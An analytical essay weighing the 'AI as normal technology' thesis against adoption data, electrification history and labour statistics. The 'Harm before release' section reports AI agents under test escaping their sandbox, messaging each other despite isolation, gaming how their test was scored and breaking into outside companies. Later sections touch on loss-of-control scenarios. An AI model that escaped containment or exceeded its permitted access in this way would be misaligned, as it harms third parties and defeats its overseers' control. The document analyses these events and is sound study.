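Kapoor and Narayanan's essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) describes how AI spreads gradually. It starts from the classic theory of how innovations spread, which separates developing a technology from adopting it, and divides each part into two stages. In his talk on the essay, Narayanan gives each of the four stages its own measure of progress and its own limits on speed.

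| Stage | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | Studies of whether the tool improves people's work | Capable models are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Surveys of users | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

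A model can do very well at one stage and poorly at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' work isn't answering exam questions, and a tool that invents court cases is dangerous to them. Small error rates also add up. An AI agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time.

Safety concerns slow early adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, many applied systems still run on decades-old statistical tools. In a later guide to their argument, published in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but much of this use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, 12 per cent asked a chatbot for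 a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Doctors have to consider malpractice suits, professional codes and the rules on medical devices, which a better model does not change.

Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict, because it often requires many people to change together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, remarks that buying more Nvidia chips cannot speed up such changes.

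Narayanan also thinks slow adoption holds back invention. In his view, AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. If so, developers can't perfect a system in the laboratory before releasing it.

The two authors expect AI's effects to unfold over decades even if its capabilities keep improving fast, so they were puzzled when readers who found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing took this as support for the essay. Their claim is about what happens after a model exists, so how good a model is doesn't count as evidence for or against it.

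### How factories adopted electricity

American factories began using electric motors in the mid-1880s. In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machines, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. He suggested that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, compiled horsepower figures that cover the years that followed.

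| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Share of motor capacity running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1925 | 73% | 60% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Other estimates are slightly lower. Devine (1983) put the share at about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used a motor.

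David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the delay mainly by the cost of abandoning factories that still worked. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors often just added them to this equipment. Each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines, an arrangement known as group drive. It saved some energy but left the building and the order of work unchanged.

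The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of production. Materials moved through it faster, and a manager could alter one department without stopping the others. But these gains usually required a new factory, and few owners would build one while the old one still made money. Electricity also had to become cheap. Its real price fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917, after state regulation had largely freed utilities from town governments and investors had paid for regional networks.

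Productivity grew faster after the reorganisation. For about thirty years, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity was one cause, and higher wages were another. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better at the same time as electricity made it possible.

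Early adopters can gain from a technology even while national productivity rises slowly. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified increased their productivity and output compared with those who did not. It attributes the delays to missing complements, such as transmission lines and finance. Some of AI's complements already exist. Jordan Schneider, the host of the podcast ChinaTalk, pointed out in an interview with Jeffrey Ding that America already has a nationally integrated economy and a venture capital industry. AI may therefore spread faster than electricity did, even if firms find it just as hard to reorganise.

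### Does adoption decide which countries lead?

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* applies this history to competition between states. He expects the advantage to go to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, and to appear late, often four or five decades after the invention. He argues against the view that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, which scholars call leading sectors. On that view, governments should watch who makes the breakthroughs and who exports the most advanced products.

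| Case | Leading sector | Technology that mattered more, according to Ding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in the first industrial revolution | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery, used across many industries | Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands |
| Germany and the United States, about 1870 to 1914 | German chemicals | Manufacturing with interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain in productivity |
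| Japan and the United States in the late twentieth century | Japanese consumer electronics and chip components | Computers, used across the economy | Japan reached about 90 per cent of American productivity, then stalled |

In each case Ding traces the winner's success to a broad supply of ordinary engineers. Besides James Watt, Britain had many machinists and mechanics who could install and adapt the new machines. Other countries had more of the best research centres than America, but America's land-grant universities taught practical mechanical engineering all over the country. Japan built excellent computing departments at some universities but trained too few software engineers overall, while the United States could draw on immigrants and on a decentralised university system that developed computer science courses quickly. Ding also discusses the Soviet Union, which had plenty of scientists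 and research money but a planned economy that was bad at spreading their discoveries.

Britain is a weaker test of the theory than Germany or Japan. It led in both cotton and machinery, so both theories predict that it would become the leading economic power, and only the timing and breadth of its growth can distinguish them. Germany and Japan each excelled in a leading sector and still failed to become the leading power. But they also differed from the United States in other ways. America had a far larger home market than Germany, and Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation.

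Another risk is choosing the decisive technology in hindsight. David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown so long that they may include more revolutions than actually occurred. Someone who already knows that America won can look for a technology that America adopted well, and interchangeable parts are a less obvious choice for the years after 1870 than electricity or steel. A fairer test would name the technology and the measure of adoption before anyone knows the winner, as Ding has in effect done with AI.

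The role of skills is uncertain too. Teddy Collins, who co-hosted the interview, suggested that having a skilled population is different from being willing to rebuild workplaces. Ding agreed, and said he focuses on skills partly because the strength of vested interests is hard to measure. That is sensible, but it could make skills look more important than they are.

In his Senate testimony, Ding limited his claim to economic competition and said it had less bearing on military power, prestige and control of supply chains. He also noted that countries good at inventing are often good at adopting, partly because inventing a technology gives them a head start. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and adoption. The United States had an average world rank of 11.9 for innovation and 26.9 for adoption, while China had 13.8 and 47.2. These rankings predate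 today's language models. His theory gives strong reason to doubt that inventing AGI first would by itself bring lasting economic leadership, but it doesn't cover the sudden military advantage Aschenbrenner predicts.

### Fitting a curve to AI

The use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly while few people have the technology, fastest when about half do, and slowly again when only the reluctant are left. The usual formula is

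A(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where A is the share of firms that have adopted, t0 is the date when half have, and k is the speed. The formula has a convenient property. If a share A of firms use AI, the odds that a given firm uses it are A/(1 − A), and the logarithm of these odds rises by k every year. Two readings are therefore enough to fit the curve.

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. The share that had rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent by July 2026, a rise that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discusses in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The odds that a firm had used AI rose from 0.18/0.82, or 0.220, to 0.22/0.78, or 0.282. The logarithm of the odds rose by 0.25 in two-thirds of a year, so the growth rate k is about 0.375 a year. On this logistic curve, half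 of American firms will use AI around the end of 2029 and 90 per cent in 2035.

The same formula fits electrification fairly well. The horsepower figures for 1899 and 1919 give a k of about 0.16, which implies a share of 86 per cent in 1929. The actual share was 82 per cent. At that speed, a technology takes about 27 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, compared with less than 12 years at AI's apparent speed.

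However, the forecast for AI is based on a rise of four percentage points, and the survey readings fluctuate by almost that much. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), they stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Small changes to the starting point change the forecast by years.

| Assumption | k | Half of firms | 90 per cent of firms |
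|---|---|---|---|
| 17% rising to 22% | 0.48 | Early 2029 | Late 2033 |
| 18% rising to 22% | 0.38 | End of 2029 | Late 2035 |
| 20% rising to 22% | 0.18 | Mid-2033 | 2045 |
| 18% rising to 22%, but only 60% of firms ever adopt | 0.45 | Spring 2031 | Never |

Rounding alone can shift the forecast by years. If the true shares were 18.5 and 21.5 per cent, 90 per cent of firms would be using AI in late 2038, but if they were 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, this would happen five years earlier. The basic formula also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI, a weakness shown in the last row of the table. Two readings aren't enough to test that assumption or to show whether k is rising.

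A longer series would help, but the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, so more firms answer yes. In *Firms using AI*, a chart of the survey results, Poleg warns readers not to treat the jump as growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that use grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025 under the old question, which implies a k of at least 0.52. With that k from July 2026 onward, half of firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028.

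The pace of adoption also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. The survey counts a bakery and a bank as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI at the turn of the year employed 32 per cent of workers. At the same k, half of workers would work at firms that use AI by the end of 2027, two years before half of firms use it. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, only about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI in August 2026, compared with more than a third of the largest.

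### Wide use and small effects

A firm in the Census survey counts as a user if it has used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so one employee who drafts advertisements with a chatbot could be enough. In the Census working paper, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. About two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace them, and just 2 per cent of firms reported employing fewer people because of it. The figures for electrification measure more extensive use, the share of machine power that motors supplied, so comparing the two overstates how fast AI has spread relative to electricity.

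Hours of work are a closer equivalent. Narayanan cites estimates that about 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but that only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involve it. If AI makes people a quarter more productive while they use it, this would raise labour productivity by roughly 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. The estimates are old by AI's standards, and use at work has grown since. Allen reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that growth was strongest in the latest quarter.

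The best evidence of fast adoption is the number of people who use chatbots. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and by 2026 reportedly had 1.2 billion weekly users. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a tool is weak evidence of how much people do with it. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on a given day.

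This is a good example of shallow use, but the use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Most users had been held back by a menu, and OpenAI removed that obstacle for all of them at once. Another argument for gradual spread was that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after the early rush, since it had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. It has since grown about sixfold, although the counts may not be strictly comparable. Reorganising a hospital will take longer than redesigning a menu, but some barriers that look like human habits are faults in the product.

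*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that use AI more broadly tend to do better commercially. AI may be improving their results, but successful firms also have more money to spend on new tools, and a correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were also more likely to report cutting staff. Once the study controlled for those two factors, wider use by individual workers had no clear link to staff cuts. This pattern would fit the history of electrification, in which electric motors made little difference until owners reorganised factories around them.

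Even where AI makes people more productive, society may gain little. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people in law and science compete so hard that they use the gains to outdo each other. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write longer briefs in less time, neither is better off.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that scientists have adopted AI quickly. Between 2012 and 2022, before most researchers had used a language model, the number of papers using AI quadrupled across 20 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that understanding grew nearly as fast. They think adoption was fast because a scientist can publish a flawed AI analysis long before anyone discovers the flaw, whereas a company that sells a bad AI product soon hears from its customers. This exception supports their explanation for slow adoption elsewhere, since AI spread quickly where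 the usual checks were weak.

The wider economy had changed little by spring 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observed that American growth was average and unemployment was under 5 per cent three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Radiology has kept growing since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton forecast its end. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. These facts count against predictions of immediate upheaval, but they are weaker evidence that change will stay slow. Electricity had also barely affected economic statistics in 1900, and a surge followed in the 1920s.

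### Could AI do the work of adopting itself?

The main objection to the gradual view is that AI could do the work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but a capable AI agent could itself write the software that connects it to a firm's records, clean up those records, train the staff and draft the documents that a regulator requires. Thompson makes a related point about self-improvement, that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

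Kapoor and Narayanan answer that many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital has to accept liability, a regulator has to give permission, and workers have to trust the new arrangement. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient. The parts that cause the main delays tend to involve regulation or other outside constraints.

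This answer shows that adoption takes some minimum time, but not how long. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to reorganise around AI, with seven for technical work and training and three for approvals and negotiation. If AI did all the technical work and training instantly, the hospital would still need three years. The reasoning would then be right, but the timetable would be wrong, because adoption would take a few years instead of happening "over decades". The split between the two kinds of work varies by industry, and nobody has measured it well.

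New firms could shorten the process further. In the 1920s, the full gains from electricity came mainly in new factories, whose owners had no investment in old shafts to protect. A law firm or insurer that starts out with AI agents has no old way of working to reorganise, and it could take customers from rivals that have one. Whether the gradual view is right then depends on how quickly new firms can replace old ones. Replacement could be quick in software and advertising, but it would be much slower where a newcomer needs a licence, a hospital building or decades of public trust.

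So far, agents have moved some of the human work instead of removing it. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, noted that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google did not say how many attempts it had taken to write. They accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods on certain tasks. But most firms have no engineers like Google's and could not have written that prompt.

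Another form of the objection is that AI companies can be the first to adopt their own models. They can use a new model on the day they finish training it, without a procurement process or a regulator's permission, and their work is to build better AI. If AI speeds up AI research, a possibility discussed above under self-improvement, capabilities could advance rapidly while hospitals and banks were still adopting the previous generation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of the essay, disputes the claim that each round of progress must wait for the last one to reach wide use. It reports a suggestion that a superhuman coder might develop general skills that carry over to other work with little feedback.

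The gradual view contains two claims. The first, Narayanan's claim that AI must learn from use in the world, would be false if developers could keep improving their systems in the laboratory. The second, that the economy adopts AI slowly, could still be true, because a better model would face the same regulators and the same old buildings. Kapoor and Narayanan consider slow adoption central to their argument, and wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

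### What would count against the gradual view

Kapoor and Narayanan make their view harder to test than necessary by declining to describe the world of 2035, saying that 2027 will look much like 2025, and calling their framework "as much a prescription as a prediction". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, is no more helpful when it suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, since that has no bearing on whether it is. Adoption data could settle more of the argument than either side's general claims.

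The fitted curve implies that about 29 per cent of American firms will use AI in July 2027 and 37 per cent in July 2028. If the share instead reached 40 per cent by July 2027, k would have more than doubled, which would suggest that something had removed the usual obstacles. But a rise in shallow use would prove little by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the typical firm using AI went from using it in three business functions to using it in most of them within a year or two, or if AI came to be involved in a third of working hours. If the time between a new capability and its widespread use shrinks with each generation of models, AI is probably doing some of the work of adoption.

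A surge in productivity like that of the 1920s, across most industries and before the end of this decade, would be very hard to reconcile with AI spreading over decades. The most direct test, however, would come from places where the gradual diffusion model predicts the strongest resistance, such as hospitals, courts and air traffic control. If they reorganised their work around unsupervised AI within a year or two of its becoming capable enough, external limits would have failed to hold it back. If they had barely changed by the mid-2030s, despite far better AI models, people who expect AI to drive its own adoption would have to explain why.

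## Do AI's harms also arrive gradually?

Slow adoption delays a technology's benefits, because a hospital gains nothing from a model it hasn't started using. But it delays some harms less. A criminal can use a new model the day he gets it, without an organization's approval, and can harm people who don't use AI themselves. Evidence that AI's benefits take decades to spread is therefore weak evidence that its harms will arrive as slowly.

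### Why harm might follow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan's "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University) argues that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less while companies develop it. A faulty diagnostic tool harms patients once hospitals use it, and a biased hiring tool harms applicants once employers do. If this is right, harms appear in each industry only as fast as it adopts AI, and that industry's regulators, courts and insurers can deal with them. The essay leaves out military AI, partly because much of it is classified, so it offers no reassurance about the weapons that many people fear in a race between states.

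Kapoor and Narayanan rely largely on companies' self-interest to prevent accidents. The self-driving car company Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They think its poor safety record was a large part of why it fell behind. Market pressure works best when people can quickly trace an injury to a product. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that social media companies did not suffer as Cruise did, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed anybody.

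Kapoor and Narayanan describe arms races as an old problem. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by cutting corners on safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan see no clear reason for countries to compete this way, since the country that uses an unsafe product suffers most of the accidents. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. The comparison assumes that the harm from an accident stays near the product, which is less true of internet software than of a power station.

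Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be meant for marketing or fraud, and only the person sending it knows which. They would therefore put the main defences at the targets of attacks, using email filters, secure browsers and quick software patches, and give defenders good AI to find software flaws before attackers do.

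Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. On this view, if a robot stole paperclips because somebody had told it to fetch some as fast as possible, its owners would shut it down long before giving it important work.

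Critics doubt that such filters would stop a much more capable system. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will improve itself so much that arguments about its limits no longer apply. This objection depends on that forecast being right. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a more testable claim, that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and argues that events are already refuting it. The claim is still hard to test fairly, because participants in experiments are usually asked to give up very little. In one experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, they were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

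"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that, if AI is a normal technology, catastrophes matter less than slow harms of the kind that accompanied industrialisation, such as inequality, worse working conditions and the loss of particular occupations.

### Fewer first jobs

The best-documented candidate for a slow harm is a shortage of jobs for young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate and divides them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

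Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample rose by 6 per cent, which rules out mass displacement so far.

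Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves. Both findings fit the idea that AI replaces the routine, checkable work that firms used to give beginners.

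Other explanations fit, at least partly. Google economists blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), and other researchers have blamed remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
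|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education accounts for about half of it. This could mean that graduates are having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI replaces what graduates learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

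Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, and their relative position has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points only returned them to where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release, in a decline that continued for more than three years, longer than one would expect from a rebound.

National data raise a more serious doubt. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll records but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen attribute the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. They do not claim to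 have shown that AI caused the gap. Researchers using other American and British data have found similar effects on hiring, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, but Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the field as still in its "first inning".

A rough calculation suggests that AI is unlikely to be the whole cause. Firms that use AI employ about a third of American workers, as the section on adoption explained. If they also employ a third of the young people in exposed jobs, and only they cut back, they would have had to reduce that employment by almost 60 per cent relative to the trend. The payroll sample contains more large firms, which use AI more, but even if the share were two-thirds, the reduction would be 28 per cent. AI could be the whole cause only if the firms using it had drastically changed whom they hire, or if many other firms had stopped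 hiring beginners because they expected to use it soon.

Whatever its cause, the gap has grown gradually, as the gradual view predicts. It took 32 months to reach 15 per cent and another 11 to reach 19, so it has widened by between a third and a half of a percentage point a month and has not accelerated. This pace has given researchers time to notice the problem and argue about it. Graduates in 2026 have less time to adjust, because they need a first job that year.

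### Harm before release

In July 2026 a harm arrived much faster. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents probably were. In August METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The damage disclosed by then was limited, according to Scientific American.

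According to Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Anthropic soon revealed that its own system had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic counted three affected organisations and traced the problem back to April. Kahn (2026) adds in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that the company temporarily paused some of its training. Two more incidents came to light later, one in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and one in June at an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites both as examples of how such events can go unreported. Other cases therefore probably remain unknown.

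These events fit poorly with the gradual view because the harm occurred during development. No customer had adopted the agents yet, so slow adoption could not protect anybody. Kapoor and Narayanan expect testing to expose a dangerous system before it can do damage, but here the damage occurred during testing. Their argument from self-interest is also weaker in this case, since the victim was another company and not a customer who could take its business elsewhere.

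The incident also bears on one of the essay's predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss AI that exploits the letter of its instructions, such as an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points without finishing the race. They expected such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. METR thought the agents in July were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which is a similar fault, and they were effective enough to break into a company. This falls far short of the catastrophe the essay calls speculative. But people can now study a real case of a capable system pursuing a goal in ways its developer didn't intend, instead of relying on thought experiments about paperclips.

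Some experts, including former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, think the alarm is misplaced. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. In her view, talk of machines with intentions benefits OpenAI by excusing the company and making its products sound powerful. The practices she has in mind are similar to those in "AI as Normal Technology", which recommends giving a system access only to what it needs and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit.

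Others stress what the models did. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* treats the incident as new evidence that a capable agent will sometimes override its instructions to reach a goal, and asks why nobody stopped it sooner. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the industry had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that models had since become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

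Khlaaf and Saxe can both be right. A weaker model would have done little harm in the same badly closed environment, and proper containment would have prevented the attack by keeping even this model from reaching Hugging Face. Companies now need containment to work every time, because failures do more harm as models become more capable. A company is not close to that standard if it can't say for a week whether its own agents attacked somebody.

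Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems inevitably produce accidents. The essay compares the attack to the Morris worm of November 1988. A graduate student wrote the worm to measure the size of the internet, but it disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Within weeks, this led to the first emergency response team for computer security. The team began with four part-time workers, and building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005. The comparison partly supports the gradual view, because institutions did learn from a sudden failure. But they needed more than fifteen years to do it, and the essay suggests there is probably less time now.

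### What Kapoor and Narayanan say about speed

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) addressed fast harm two months before the July attack. It responds to Thompson, who accepted the two authors' account of the economy but not their account of the dangers. Their forecast for jobs depends on slow adoption, but their forecast for misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". On their account, the slow spread of AI through hospitals is therefore not a reason to stop worrying about hackers.

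The two authors base their optimism about hacking on history. For years, automatic tools that anybody could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The two authors accept that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk in the next such change.

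This argument fits deliberate attacks better than the events of July, when nobody meant to attack Hugging Face. Those events do support it in one way, because Hugging Face could not defend itself with OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had kept powerful tools from a victim, which is the danger Kapoor and Narayanan warned of in 2025.

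Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the incidents themselves is less clear. *At a glance* lists the main essays from their newsletter, and in early September 2026 none of the titles referred to the July attack. The list is a selection, so they may well have commented elsewhere. One listed essay, from August, argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. That would be a reason to doubt rapid self-improvement, but it has little bearing on whether agents can break into a company.

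### From capability to damage

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability, among other dangers, under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" for hacking ability for the first time, as a precaution. After the July attack, Platformer asked OpenAI whether the model involved had reached the top level, "Critical", and got no answer. On 1 September OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The step from High to Critical took about seven months, during which the share of American firms using AI rose by only a few percentage points.

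OpenAI assigns this kind of rating to its own products, based on what a model could do rather than the damage it causes. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and the targets can repair their software. The rating is good evidence that a dangerous ability can appear much faster than organisations change, but not of how often people will use that ability.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk, some with the help of AI models and the rest with only the internet. The models were very good at answering written questions about biology, but the people who used them were not significantly more likely to complete the whole sequence of tasks, so finding the right answers was apparently not the main obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the same point the previous May, arguing that biological attacks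 require materials and equipment, as well as practical skill that nobody can learn from text alone.

The trial is only moderately reassuring. With about 75 people in each group, it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate if only a handful of people succeeded without AI. It tested beginners, so it provides little evidence of how much AI could help trained people. It also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, and no comparable trial has tested newer ones.

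The trial and the July attack together suggest why some abilities become harmful faster than others. In biology, a person with a good answer still has to carry out many physical steps to produce a dangerous result, and each step can fail. In hacking, the AI system can often act on its own answer, so a new ability can do damage within days.

### Sorting harms by speed and spread

How quickly a harm happens depends largely on how many people have to act first. Thousands of employers have to change their hiring before young people as a group lose out, whereas one containment failure is enough to cause an intrusion. How widely a harm spreads is a separate matter. The table below is a judgement based on the evidence above, and its lower rows are much less certain than its upper ones.

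| Harm | How fast it arrives | How widely it spreads | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer first jobs | Years | Many firms, mostly one age group | Employers' hiring decisions |
| Discrimination, surveillance, loss of trust | Years | Whole societies | Adoption by institutions |
| Accidents with AI products | As each product spreads | Mainly the places that use it | Sales, regulation and lawsuits |
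| AI-assisted fraud | Weeks or months | Many victims, often with small losses | How quickly criminals learn |
| Intrusion by agents under test | Days | A few organisations so far | The developer's containment |
| Deliberate attack through shared software | Days | Potentially every user | How quickly defenders repair flaws |
| Biological attack | Long preparation, then sudden | One place at first, possibly the world | Materials and practical skill |
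| Loss of control of far more capable AI | Unknown | Possibly everyone | Disputed |

The gradual view describes the first three rows well. People can watch these harms develop, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues have done month by month with payroll records, and correct a policy that fails. For an intrusion or an attack through shared software, statistics come too late to serve as a warning, so the victim's protections have to be in place beforehand.

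The speed or severity of a harm can also change. Job losses would come faster if AI agents removed the obstacles to their own adoption. Attacks through shared software would do less damage if defenders used the same models to fix flaws first. Loss of control is the only harm where the two camps disagree about the type of harm as well as its size. Kapoor and Narayanan expect many smaller failures and corrections before anything irreversible could happen, while the AI Futures Project expects AI self-improvement to leave no time for them.

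None of the sudden harms so far required AGI, and none gave whoever caused it a lasting advantage. OpenAI's agents did in a few days what proponents of the gradual view would not have expected from a product still being tested, and OpenAI gained no advantage over its rivals from it. A government can therefore take sudden harm seriously without accepting that AI development has an endpoint, or that the first country to reach it will win.

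## What has the race framing done to AI regulation?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before any customer had adopted them, which is a reason to regulate how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. Opponents in Washington often answer that such rules would hand the lead to China. The argument is older than ChatGPT. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg used it in 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.

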